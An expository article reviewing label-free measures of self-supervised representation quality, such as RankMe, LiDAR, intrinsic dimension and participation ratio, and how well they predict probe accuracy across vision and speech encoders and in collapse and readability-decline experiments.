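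Garrido and colleagues say a high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. With VICReg on Stanford Cars, for example, raising the covariance weight from 1 to 16 increased RankMe from 1,088 to 1,938 but lowered accuracy from 58.9% to 51.1%. A high rank is also not strictly necessary. One network, trained with a contrastive variant of VICReg, had a RankMe of only 23, yet a probe on its representation scored 62.1% on ImageNet's thousand classes. A probe on its embeddings scored 25.9%, so the low rank limited the representation probe much less than the embedding probe.

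The RankMe paper also advises against using RankMe to compare different methods. SimCLR's best network had a RankMe of 299 and scored 68.5%, while a VICReg network with a RankMe of 1,809 scored 68.2%.

### LiDAR: counting only useful directions

A method that directly rewards variance in every direction can raise RankMe without learning anything useful. Thilak and colleagues therefore count only the directions that distinguish one image from another. They make several augmented views of each image and compute two covariance matrices. The matrix B describes how the average embeddings of different images vary, and the matrix S describes how the views of one image vary around their average, plus a small constant on the diagonal. LiDAR is the effective rank, on eigenvalues, of

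$$S^{-1/2}\, B\, S^{-1/2}$$

Suppose an embedding has ten uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1.1. In two of them, 1.0 of the variance lies between images and 0.1 between views of the same image. The other eight are random noise, drawn independently for each view. RankMe is 10. In the LiDAR matrix, the two useful coordinates have eigenvalues of about 10 and the noisy ones about 0, so LiDAR is 2. The objection about linear layers does not apply to LiDAR, because stretching or rotating the embedding does not change its value, apart from the effect of the small constant.

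LiDAR still does not measure whether a direction is useful for a later task. It counts any feature that stays the same across views, even a trivial one, and discounts features that the augmentations change, such as colour, even though a later task may need them.

Thilak and colleagues compared the measures by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. A τ of 0.50 means that 75% of pairs are ordered correctly, and 0.82 means 91%. They also tested a version of RankMe computed on augmented images. One of the methods, data2vec, predicts the representations of hidden parts of an image, as I-JEPA does.

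| Method | RankMe | RankMe, augmented images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| I-JEPA, one setting varied at a time | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, all settings random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

For SimCLR, selecting a network by LiDAR gave 58.9% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for RankMe and 59.1% for the best available network. The gap between the two methods was larger for data2vec, where LiDAR gave 59.4%, RankMe gave 48.7%, and the best network had 60.4%. In I-JEPA, the effective rank rose early in training and then fell quickly, and accuracy peaked far from the highest rank.

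The VICReg row overstates LiDAR's advantage, because Thilak and colleagues computed both measures on the representations, whereas RankMe was designed for embeddings. On VICReg's long embeddings, LiDAR did badly and in some cases correlated negatively with accuracy. When I-JEPA's settings were chosen at random, RankMe computed on augmented images ranked the networks best, so some of LiDAR's advantage elsewhere may come from using augmented images. LiDAR is also hard to compare across methods, because each method makes its views differently.

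### Early prediction in speech models

Choosing among models before training ends would save compute. Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, trained 30 speech models for 200,000 steps each, varying the batch size and the share of audio hidden. They used BEST-RQ, a non-contrastive method that trains a network to predict codes for the hidden parts of a recording. Its loss is a misleading guide to model quality because hiding more audio makes the task harder, which raises the loss but can improve what the network learns.

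An earlier adaptation of RankMe to speech summed the vectors of each recording and computed the effective rank of the sums. Whetten and colleagues instead computed the effective rank of a single matrix containing the vectors for every moment of every recording, using about an hour of audio. The correlation between this rank after 50,000 training steps and the transcription error rate after 200,000 steps was −0.90, so models with a higher early rank tended to make fewer errors. The correlation with the error rate was −0.77 for the summed version and −0.30 for the training loss.

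By the paper's figures, training all 30 models for 400,000 steps would take about 16,800 hours of GPU time. Training all of them for 50,000 steps and continuing only the five with the highest rank would take about 4,550 hours.

The early rank did not predict final performance on other tasks. Its correlation with the final error rate was +0.16 for transcribing Basque and +0.32 for speaker verification, whereas a useful measure would have a negative correlation. There was little difference to predict, since the final models' Basque error rates differed by at most 2.8 percentage points and 90% of the models were within one point of each other in speaker verification. Even on the original task, the rank became less informative with training, and after 200,000 steps its correlation with the error rate at that point was only −0.63.

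Labels are still the better guide when they are available. The results of a brief labelled test after 50,000 steps had a correlation of 0.95 with the final error rate.

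## Comparing 260 pretrained vision models

Anyone who downloads a network to classify their own images has to choose among models that differ in architecture, size and training method. Garrido and colleagues advise against using RankMe to compare such models. Arputharaj and colleagues tested RankMe and other label-free measures in this setting, on 260 pretrained image encoders. Of these, 209 were trained with labels, 32 without labels and 19 both ways.

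They measured each encoder's output on six image collections: CIFAR-100, ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes), Flowers-102, Places-365 (scenes) and EuroSAT (satellite images of land use). They scored the representations with two classifiers. One is a linear probe fitted by least squares, which has an exact solution and needs no tuning. The other gives each new image the label of its nearest neighbour.

Arputharaj and colleagues compared each measure with accuracy using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the two rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. Many of the 260 models are closely related, including more than a dozen ResNet-50s that differ only in their training recipe. Treating every model as independent evidence would overstate the certainty, so they estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole groups of models with the same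 base architecture, nominal dimension and training objective. They also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the correlations found significant.

| Dataset | RankMe | RankMe / d | NESum | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | *−0.14* | 0.23 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | *−0.05* | *0.10* | −0.63 |
| Food-101 | 0.38 | *−0.10* | 0.41 | −0.37 |
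| Flowers-102 | *0.09* | *−0.20* | 0.41 | −0.76 |
| Places-365 | 0.46 | *0.01* | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT | 0.42 | −0.55 | −0.26 | −0.21 |

*Spearman correlation with linear-probe accuracy over all models. Values in italics are not statistically significant.*

Models with a higher RankMe tend to be more accurate, but the correlation is weak to moderate. The ImageNet row is the least trustworthy, because most of the models used ImageNet in training.

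### How much of the correlation is width

RankMe seems to track accuracy much better within a single architecture family. Arputharaj and colleagues split 234 of the models into four families: ConvNeXt, RegNet, ResNet and ViT (vision transformers). RankMe correlated significantly with accuracy in 23 of the 24 combinations of family and dataset, all except ViT on ImageNet. Among RegNets, the correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.94.

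However, a family usually comes in several sizes, and larger versions have more coordinates and more parameters. The RegNets in the pool range from 368 coordinates and 2.8 million parameters to 4,920 coordinates and 276.5 million parameters. RankMe cannot exceed the nominal dimension d, so it tends to be higher for larger members of a family, which are usually more accurate for many other reasons.

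Dividing RankMe by d removed the positive correlation almost everywhere. The correlation was still significantly positive in only one of the same 24 combinations, and it was significantly negative in eight. *Manekko* (2026), a study of encoders for three-dimensional medical scans, reports a similar result. The encoder with by far the highest effective rank relative to its maximum, 0.83, performed worse than three others.

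Dividing by nominal dimension is a crude control because it can rank a wide network below a narrower one that has fewer effective dimensions. Comparing models of similar width is more informative. Arputharaj and colleagues also sorted the models into four bands of nominal dimension, with boundaries at 520, 960 and 1,792. RankMe was significantly positive in only 3 of 24 combinations and significantly negative in two. All three positive results were in the widest band, where nominal dimension still varies from 1,920 to 4,920.

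For each way of grouping the models, the next table shows the number of combinations in which a measure was significant in the expected direction, which is positive for the first three measures and negative for intrinsic dimension.

| Grouping | Combinations | RankMe | RankMe / d | NESum | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| By architecture | 24 | 23 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
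| By nominal dimension | 24 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Trained without labels | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Trained with labels | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The drop from 23 to 3 suggests that width accounts for most of RankMe's success within families, but it does not prove this. Each band of width mixes architectures, and differences between architectures could hide a real effect. Arputharaj and colleagues did not compute RankMe's correlation with accuracy while holding both width and architecture fixed. Garrido and colleagues held both fixed when they varied the settings of one method on one encoder, so the new results do not contradict theirs.

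### Training objective and choice of probe

Among the 32 self-supervised models, RankMe's correlation was significant only on Places-365 (0.41) and EuroSAT (0.62). NESum, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, had significant correlations on all six datasets, from 0.37 to 0.89. Arputharaj and colleagues attribute this to self-supervised losses, which push networks to spread their vectors out, while training with labels does not.

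The self-supervised group has only 32 networks, and its membership is not entirely clear. The published list labels more than 32 networks as self-supervised, including two vision transformers that trained on ImageNet-12k and then on ImageNet-1k. It labels close relatives of those two as supervised, even though they have the same training history. Most of the group was trained with VICReg, DINO or their successors, which use no negative pairs, so these correlations are only indirect evidence about SimCLR.

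The choice of probe also matters. With the nearest-neighbour classifier, NESum's correlation over all models rose from 0.23 to 0.50 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.10 to 0.40 on ImageNet. One would expect this if nearest-neighbour search uses weak directions less than a linear probe does.

The effect was more extreme on DTD, a set of texture photographs in the study's wider collection of ten datasets. Among ResNets, RankMe's correlation with accuracy was −0.69 when accuracy was measured with a least-squares probe and +0.68 when it was measured with nearest neighbours, although the networks and their RankMe values were the same. The least-squares probe probably caused the discrepancy, because DTD has 1,880 training images, most of the ResNets represent each image with 2,048 coordinates, and a nearly unpenalised least-squares fit often does badly when those two numbers are close.

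Similarly, a large shared direction in the vectors (the cone effect) seems to hurt searches that use cosine similarity far more than it hurts linear classifiers. Arputharaj and colleagues computed Self-Cluster, a score that is 0 when the vectors spread evenly over a sphere and 1 when they all point the same way. Many supervised vision transformers scored close to 1. Across the vision transformers, Self-Cluster had a correlation of −0.89 with nearest-neighbour accuracy but only −0.14 (not significant) with linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-100.

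### Intrinsic dimension as a predictor

Intrinsic dimension was the most consistent predictor in the pooled data, with a significant negative correlation on every dataset. The strength of the correlation hardly depended on the probe, but part of it reflects model size. After Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters, the correlation weakened from −0.60 to −0.43 on CIFAR-100 and vanished on Places-365 (−0.02), but remained strong on ImageNet (−0.67). Architecture also matters, since the correlation among ResNets was significant on only two of the six datasets.

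The idea goes back to Ansuini and colleagues (2019), who studied networks trained with labels. According to the summary in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026), they found that networks whose last layer had a lower intrinsic dimension were more accurate on test images. When they trained on partly wrong labels, the intrinsic dimension fell and then rose as the network began to memorise the errors, while test accuracy rose and then fell.

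*IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) extended the comparison to 33 self-supervised and vision-language models. Intrinsic dimension had a Spearman correlation of −0.74 with linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 0.49 for RankMe. The largest model, a seven-billion-parameter DINOv3 network, had a far higher RankMe than a smaller DINOv3 model of similar accuracy, which again suggests that width affects RankMe.

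Mordacq and colleagues explain the link with a bound on the test error of a network that fits its training data perfectly. For N labelled examples on a surface of dimension m, the bound is proportional to

$$N^{-1/m}$$

This is roughly the typical gap between neighbouring examples. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the gap is about 0.25 when m = 10 and 0.49 when m = 20, so a new image is more likely to have a labelled example nearby when m is small. The formula bounds the error but does not predict it, and two models with the same intrinsic dimension can differ in accuracy.

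### Why high linear and low intrinsic dimension can go together

In the pooled data, models with higher accuracy tend to have a higher RankMe and a lower intrinsic dimension. The winding curve in 512 coordinates had a high linear dimension and an intrinsic dimension of 1, and the same combination can help a linear probe. Suppose an encoder receives photographs of an object on a turntable at angle θ, and the task is to separate the first and third quarter-turns from the second and fourth.

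| Encoder's output | RankMe | Intrinsic dimension | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos θ, sin θ | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ | 4 | 1 | 100% |
| cos θ, sin θ and four coordinates of random noise | 6 | 5 | 75% |

The first encoder places the photographs on a circle. A straight line can cut off only one arc of a circle, so it misclassifies at least one quarter-turn. The second encoder bends the circle into four dimensions, where the sign of sin 2θ gives the answer. The photographs still differ only in angle, so the intrinsic dimension stays at 1. The third encoder has the highest RankMe but no more useful information than the first, and the noise shows up in its intrinsic dimension.

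A good representation can therefore have few underlying factors of variation and still spread them over many linear directions, where a linear probe can use them. For example, when Mordacq and colleagues trained one vision transformer with DINO, RankMe rose and intrinsic dimension fell as accuracy improved. The representation's width stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain the rise in RankMe.

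However, low intrinsic dimension was not always the better guide for choosing a method's settings. Mordacq and colleagues trained networks with many settings of three methods, then used each measure to choose one network per method.

| Method | Lowest intrinsic dimension | Highest RankMe | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 65.5% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| DINO | 65.5% | 63.6% | 69.1% |
| I-JEPA | 66.4% | 61.9% | 66.5% |

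*ImageNet accuracy of the chosen network.*

RankMe identified the best VICReg network, perhaps because VICReg's loss directly rewards variance in every direction. Intrinsic dimension worked better than RankMe for DINO and much better for I-JEPA.

### What the estimates of intrinsic dimension measure

It is less clear whether the estimates measure dimension. Arputharaj and colleagues used TwoNN, which uses the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Mordacq and colleagues point out that TwoNN fails on points spaced evenly along a curve. Each point's two nearest neighbours are then almost equally far away, so the logarithm of the ratio is close to zero and the estimate goes to infinity, although the true dimension is 1. This could matter for contrastive learning, since negative pairs push vectors towards even spacing.

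Mordacq and colleagues instead connect all the points with the shortest network of lines and measure how its total length grows with the number of points. On a curve the length stops growing, while on a flat surface it doubles when the number of points quadruples. Their method avoids the problem with evenly spaced points, and its dimension estimates also correlate negatively with accuracy, so the correlation is unlikely to be a quirk of TwoNN.

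*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) concludes that common estimators are heavily biased in high dimensions and do not track the true intrinsic dimension from layer to layer. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) explains that a layer cannot raise the true dimension of its input if it can stretch distances only by a bounded factor. Yet estimates often rise in the early layers of real networks, so they must also respond to something else, such as changes in the ratios between distances. The estimates can still predict accuracy, but this is weak evidence that good representations lie on low-dimensional surfaces.

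### Fifty-two ImageNet classifiers

Yadav reached a more favourable conclusion about linear dimension. The study covers 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families, with 1.2 to 306 million parameters and accuracies from 58.1% to 85.8%. Yadav used 2,000 images to measure the participation ratio of each model's last representation before the classification head.

| Images used | Correlation with accuracy | After controlling for size |
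|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.67 |

These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line. To control for model size, Yadav predicted accuracy and participation ratio from the logarithm of the parameter count, then correlated the errors of the two predictions.

Controlling for parameter count accounts poorly for other differences between architectures. The VGG networks in the pool have 133 to 144 million parameters but score only 69.0% to 74.2%, below every EfficientNet, the smallest of which has 5 million. Yadav did not control for nominal dimension or architecture family, the two factors that changed RankMe's results most in the larger study. The analysis also treats the 52 models as independent, although most families contribute several sizes of one design. The paper does not describe fitting a new classifier for CIFAR-10,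 so both rows may use ImageNet accuracy and differ only in the images used to compute the participation ratio.

Yadav found the opposite relationship in language models. Eight text encoders fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative had participation ratios from 1.27 to 4.43, and those with lower ratios tended to be more accurate. The correlation between participation ratio and accuracy was −0.96, or −0.90 after controlling for size. For four encoders on a three-class task, the correlation was −0.94.

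The number of classes may explain the reversal. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) describes neural collapse, in which the last-layer vectors of each class contract to their average during training. If C class averages are equally far apart, they vary equally along C − 1 directions, so the participation ratio approaches C − 1. With two classes this limit is 1, so the ratio falls toward 1 as the classifier gets better trained. With ImageNet's thousand classes the limit is 999, so dimension can rise with accuracy.

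Other results in the same paper only partly fit this explanation. Eleven networks that Yadav trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 had participation ratios from 1.9 to 4.2, well below 9, and the more accurate ones had higher ratios. But a ResNet-18 in this group scored 94.4% with a ratio of 4.1, while one from a separate experiment scored only 86.8% with a ratio of 9.8.

### Adding noise and removing directions

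In that separate experiment, Yadav altered the vectors of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers just before the final layer, either by adding random noise to every coordinate or by keeping only the leading principal components. The next table shows the results for ResNet-18, whose vectors have 512 coordinates.

| Change to the vectors | Participation ratio | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 0 |
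| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 13.3 | −0.11 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 55.9 | −0.47 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.6 | 228.8 | −1.5 |
| Keep 48 components (99% of variance) | 9.6 | −0.03 |
| Keep 9 components (90%) | 8.1 | −0.05 |
| Keep 8 components (80%) | 7.4 | −3.02 |

Yadav describes the noise as degrading the geometry and concludes that effective dimension causally affects accuracy. But the noise raised effective dimension 23-fold while accuracy fell. If a higher dimension caused higher accuracy, as the correlations across the 52 classifiers might suggest, accuracy should have risen.

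The rise follows from arithmetic. Noise of variance σ² in each of d coordinates adds σ² to every eigenvalue. If T is the total variance before the noise, the new participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR}' = \frac{(T + d\sigma^2)^2}{T^2/\mathrm{PR} + 2\sigma^2 T + d\sigma^4}$$

With T = 32, which I chose to fit the data, this gives 13, 53 and 241 for the three noise levels in the table, close to the measured 13.3, 55.9 and 228.8.

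 The measured increase therefore reflects the added noise and is not evidence of any change in how the network arranges its images.

The same arithmetic explains why ResNet-18 lost so little accuracy. At a standard deviation of 0.6, the noise has a total variance of 184, almost six times that of the original vectors. But the noise is spread evenly over 512 directions, so it adds only about 3 units of variance to the nine leading directions, which hold about 29 units of the original variance.

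A ten-class linear classifier with a 512-dimensional input depends on at most ten directions of that input. Noise confined to the other 502 would raise the participation ratio without changing any predictions. Effective dimension alone therefore cannot determine the accuracy of a fixed classifier, which also depends on which directions contain the noise.

Yadav reports a correlation of −0.94 between the change in dimension and the change in accuracy, pooled over three networks, and similar values for four kinds of noise. These correlations are weak evidence of causation, because more noise both raises the dimension and lowers the accuracy, whether or not one affects the other. The pooled figure also includes an extreme case, DenseNet-121, which lost 75.7 points while the two ResNets lost less than 2 at the same noise level. Yadav attributes this to noise spreading through the network's dense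 connections, but the noise was added after those connections. A likelier reason is that DenseNet's vectors have a smaller scale, so the same noise was larger relative to them.

Removing components barely changed the participation ratio, which gives little weight to small eigenvalues, so this experiment hardly tested the effect of lowering the ratio. It does show that the classifier needed very few directions, because accuracy held up with nine components and dropped with eight, as neural collapse would predict for ten classes. The result does not extend to later tasks, which may depend on the discarded directions.

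### Why the two studies differ

The two studies use different measures, but that is probably not the main reason their results differ. In the larger study, NESum is the measure most similar to the participation ratio, since both depend mostly on the largest eigenvalues. Among the 209 supervised models, NESum's correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.08, compared with Yadav's 0.50 for the participation ratio.

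The pool of models is a more likely reason. Yadav's pool ranges from small, weak networks such as SqueezeNet, at about 58% accuracy, to ConvNeXt models at up to 85.8%. Differences between families can produce a strong overall correlation even when the correlation among models of the same design is weak. The larger pool has many versions of the same few architectures, so more of its comparisons are between similar networks.

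Yadav's sample of 2,000 images has only about two per ImageNet class. The resulting bias roughly preserves the order of the participation ratios, so it could weaken or distort a correlation but would not easily create one.

The tasks also differ. Yadav mostly relates dimension to accuracy on the task the networks were trained on, whereas Arputharaj and colleagues fit new classifiers on datasets that most of the networks had not seen. NESum's correlation with accuracy was 0.41 for classifying a hundred kinds of food and −0.26 for classifying ten kinds of land use, so even the sign of the relationship can change with the task. To separate these explanations, one could compute the participation ratio for all 260 models and compare only those with the same architecture and nominal dimension.

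## Runs in which effective dimension and quality come apart

Networks in a large comparison differ in many ways, so a correlation between effective dimension and quality is hard to interpret. Experiments that change one part of training are easier to interpret, and in some of them effective dimension and quality moved in opposite directions. In one, a network that had collapsed more was more accurate. In another, effective rank rose while known properties of the images became harder to recover from the representation.

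### SimSiam on growing shares of ImageNet

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 encoders with SimSiam, which uses only positive pairs, on 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ImageNet. Every run took 500,000 steps with batches of 256 images, so the networks trained on 1% saw each of their roughly 12,800 images about 10,000 times, while those trained on the full dataset saw each image about 100 times.

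To measure collapse, Li and colleagues compute the singular values σ of the representations, find the share of their sum that the first i values hold, and average this share over all i:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_i}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_d}$$

The AUC is close to 0.5 when all singular values are equal and 1 when only one is above zero, so a higher value means more collapse. For singular values in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 : 1 and eight coordinates, the cumulative shares are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1 five times, and the AUC is 0.875. With the same four values and four coordinates, it is 0.75. Like RankMe divided by d, the AUC therefore depends on the number of unused coordinates.

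The ResNet-18 trained on 1% of the images had not collapsed. At 5%, about 80 of the 512 singular values were near zero and the AUC was slightly higher. From 10% upwards, the collapse was severe and about the same for every amount of data. Nearest-neighbour accuracy peaked at 5%, then fell and stayed roughly flat, so the most accurate network had collapsed more than the 1% network and less than the others.

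The ResNet-34 networks collapsed more overall, and they tended to collapse more when trained on more data. The only exception was the network trained on 10% of the data, which was also the most accurate.

The loss showed neither pattern. On ImageNet's validation images, it kept falling as the training set grew, even where accuracy dropped. Overfitting does not explain the drop, because with 10% or more of the training data, the training and validation losses were almost identical.

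Li and colleagues suggest that the 5% network did better than the 1% network because its much lower loss outweighed the slight collapse. They tested this trade-off on 22 ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks by predicting linear-probe accuracy from the loss and the AUC. The AUC alone explained 21% of the variation in accuracy and the loss alone 6%, but together they explained 95%. In the fitted formula, raising the AUC by 0.1 lowers predicted accuracy by about 8 points, and lowering the loss by 0.075 offsets that drop.

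Neither the loss nor the AUC is informative alone. Collapse itself lowers the loss, so a low loss can indicate either good learning or collapse, and the AUC helps to tell them apart. Li and colleagues measured the 95% on the same 22 related networks they used to fit the formula, so the formula would probably work less well on other networks.

On a second dataset, Places365, which contains 1.8 million photographs of scenes, a ResNet-18 again had its highest nearest-neighbour accuracy when trained on 5% of the images. That network had the worst validation loss of the five trained, so a low loss cannot explain its accuracy.

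### Training on one chunk at a time

Networks trained on small subsets collapsed little, so Li and colleagues divided ImageNet into 100 chunks and trained on one chunk after another, discarding each after use. In a second version they kept the old chunks, so the pool of images grew. In a third they trained on 40 chunks in turn and then switched to ordinary training on all the images. All three versions trained for the same number of steps.

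| Order of the images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes over all images | 30.0% | 16.8% | 68.1% |
| Growing pool | 33.0% | 22.2% | 67.7% |
| One chunk at a time | 44.5% | 45.0% | 55.9% |
| 40 chunks, then all images | 48.3% | 50.3% | 67.6% |

*Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet.*

Training one chunk at a time prevented collapse in the two smaller networks and raised their accuracy by 14.5 and 28.2 points. ResNet-50 had not collapsed under ordinary training, and its accuracy fell by 12.2 points, probably because the network forgot earlier chunks. Li and colleagues also tried chunked training on ResNet-18 with the contrastive method MoCo-v3 and with BYOL, which has no negatives but predicts the output of a slowly changing copy of the network. Neither had collapsed, and accuracy fell from 53.8% to 48.9% with MoCo-v3 and from 47.6% to 44.2% with BYOL.

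The remedy helped only where collapse would otherwise have occurred, which is good evidence that severe collapse hurts. This finding is compatible with the result at 5%, where the collapse was slight.

### The known-answer test

Nobody knows exactly what a good representation of a natural image should contain, so *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) uses simulated images whose content is known. The simulator imitates a calorimeter, a particle detector whose layers absorb a particle's energy and record how it spreads. Each image has four layers of 64 × 64 cells.

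Apart from random scatter, three numbers determine an image. Two shape coordinates set how deep in the detector the energy peaks and how broad the peak is, and the particle's energy sets the overall brightness. The simulator draws 100 random deposits in each layer. The two views in a training pair have the same three numbers and differ only in the random draws.

Kakati trained small vision transformers with 96 output coordinates using LeJEPA, a 2025 method that uses no negative pairs. LeJEPA pulls the embeddings of two views together and adds a penalty, SIGReg, that pushes the distribution of all embeddings towards a standard normal, which has equal variance in every direction. At regular intervals, Kakati froze the encoder and fitted linear regressions to predict the three numbers from the representation. Readability is the average share of variation (R²) that these regressions explain on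 new images.

In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose, then dropped sharply and never returned to its peak. In a larger set of 28 declining runs with several settings, the median peak was 0.97 and the median final value was 0.77. An untrained encoder reached 0.56, so the decline erased roughly half of the gain from training. Meanwhile, the loss kept falling and RankMe rose.

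Almost every decline affected the same combination of the three numbers, a roughly equal weighting of all three. Two other combinations stayed almost perfectly readable, so a count of readable properties would have fallen from three towards two while the effective rank rose.

### Checks on the rise and the decline

RankMe does not subtract the mean of the vectors, and in these runs the mean was the largest direction in the spectrum. Its share fell during the decline, which raised RankMe. Kakati therefore repeated the calculation on centred vectors for 13 declining runs. RankMe had risen in all 13 without centring. With centring it still rose in 11, as did the participation ratio, so the mean explains only part of the rise.

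The decline also appeared with two nonlinear probes, and in 12 of the 13 runs neither scored better than the linear probe on the final network. The experiment shows that the missing combination became harder to read, but a different probe might still recover it, so the network may not have erased it. In the median run, the effective rank of the projector's output was above 15.9 out of a possible 16 both before and after the decline.

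Ten encoders trained as masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches, on the same images all ended training at their peak readability. Training on these images therefore does not always make readability decline.

None of the runs declined when Kakati gave the two views shape coordinates that were correlated but no longer identical. This suggests a possible cause in the objective. If two views share a number z exactly, every function of z also agrees between them. A network could then replace a normally distributed z with another normally distributed number that depends only on |z|. The loss and the effective dimension would be as good as before, but a linear probe could not recover z. If z instead has a correlation of 0.9 between views, any function of |z| has a correlation of at most 0.81, so encoding z itself gives a lower loss.

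Kakati cites a proof along these lines by Klindt and colleagues (2026) that the optimum of LeJEPA recovers normally distributed factors when the factors in the two views are related but not identical. The proof concerns the optimum and not the path training takes to reach it, so it does not establish why readability rose and then fell. The energy was also still identical in both views in the runs where readability did not decline, although the lost combination includes energy.

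Kakati proposes that the cause is feature suppression, in which easily learned features hold back others. Here, suppression would have to remove a feature that the network had already learned. The evidence is that the lost combination was weak from the start. In an untrained encoder, it was harder to read than most combinations, and the two views agreed on it less than on 90% of random combinations. But the combination that was hardest to read in the untrained encoder put little weight on energy, while the lost one put substantial weight on it. Kakati also considers unstable optimisation a possible cause.

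The decline matters for choosing when to stop training. Eight of eleven label-free signals were more favorable for the declining runs than for the stable ones after the decline began. Selecting a network by RankMe gave one from the start of the decline or later in all 28 declining runs. The median loss in readability was 0.21, the same as from keeping the final network. Selecting by LiDAR gave a network from that period in 27 of the 28 runs, perhaps because LiDAR counts any direction that is stable across views.

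It is unclear how common such declines are. Kakati used one simulator, small networks and two views instead of the ten that LeJEPA recommends. At the recommended strength of SIGReg, only three of ten runs declined. A model trained with SimCLR's loss learned nothing on these images, so the test does not show whether contrastive training has the same problem.

### The bias and variance of a probe

Both results are easier to understand if one separates two sources of error in a linear probe. Bias is the part of the right answer that no weighting of the coordinates can express. Variance comes from estimating the weights from a limited number of labelled examples. With n examples, k directions and labels whose noise has variance s², ordinary least squares pays an estimation cost of about

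$$\frac{s^2 k}{n}$$

More directions let a probe fit more tasks, but they also increase its estimation error on each one. Suppose the noise variance is 1, and one representation has 10 directions and misses 0.05 of the answer's variance, while another has 200 directions and misses nothing. With 1,000 labels, their errors beyond the noise are about 0.06 and 0.20, so the smaller representation is better. With 100,000 labels, they are about 0.05 and 0.002, so the larger one is better. The errors are equal at about 3,800 labels.

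In practice, probes usually include a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus κ times the sum of the squared weights. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, it keeps a share λ/(λ + κ) of the weight that least squares would give. The sum of these shares is the ridge effective dimension:

$$d_\kappa = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}$$

Unlike RankMe or the participation ratio, the ridge effective dimension depends on the probe's penalty as well as the spectrum. The probe's estimation error is at most s²/n times this dimension. For the eigenvalues 16, 9, 4 and 1, the ridge effective dimension is 3.14 at a penalty of 1 and 2.19 at a penalty of 4. Multiplying all the vectors by 10 raises it from 3.14 to 3.99 at a penalty of 1 but doesn't change RankMe.

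With 96 coordinates and 4,000 labelled images, estimation error in Kakati's test was at most 2.4% of the unexplained variance, so it cannot account for the drop in R² from 0.97 to 0.77. The drop came from higher bias. The encoder spread its variance more evenly, but the directions that gained variance did not help to predict the missing combination.

The SimSiam networks also differed mainly in bias, since they have 512 coordinates and ImageNet has about 1.28 million labelled images. The 1% network had more directions but learned them from only about 12,800 photographs, so many of those directions probably did not carry over to new images. Nearest-neighbour search has no weights to estimate, but irrelevant directions still hurt it by adding noise to the distances.

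### Four parts of probe error

To find out where errors on ImageNet come from, Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, split the error of a linear probe into four parts and estimated them for 169 pretrained networks:

- Approximation error is the training error of a network with the same architecture trained with labels.
- Usability error is how much higher the probe's training error is than that. It corresponds to bias.
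- Probe generalisation error is the further increase when one tests the probe on images that the encoder trained on but the probe did not. It corresponds to variance.
- Encoder generalisation error is the further increase on images that neither has seen.

Two ResNet-50 encoders trained with BYOL at different batch sizes show how the parts can move in opposite directions.

| Part of the error (points) | Batch of 4,096 | Batch of 64 |
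|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Usability | 2.58 | 20.92 |
| Probe generalisation | 19.72 | 14.06 |
| Encoder generalisation | 3.35 | 3.15 |
| Total | 26.50 | 38.98 |

The small batch produced a much less usable representation, but the probe overfitted less on it. In the best networks since 2019, probe generalisation has been the largest part of the error. It is far larger than s²k/n because that formula is for predicting a single number, whereas a probe for ImageNet's thousand classes on 2,048 coordinates has two million weights and only about 1,300 images per class.

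Dubois and colleagues then compared networks that differ only in the number of coordinates. Increasing the nominal dimension lowered usability error and raised probe generalisation error by almost the same amount, with coefficients of −3.9 and +3.8 on the logarithm of the dimension. They found that usability error falls as the rank of the representations rises, and concluded that the effective dimension is what matters for usability. They did not test effective dimension against probe generalisation, so they showed only that probe generalisation error rises with the number of coordinates.

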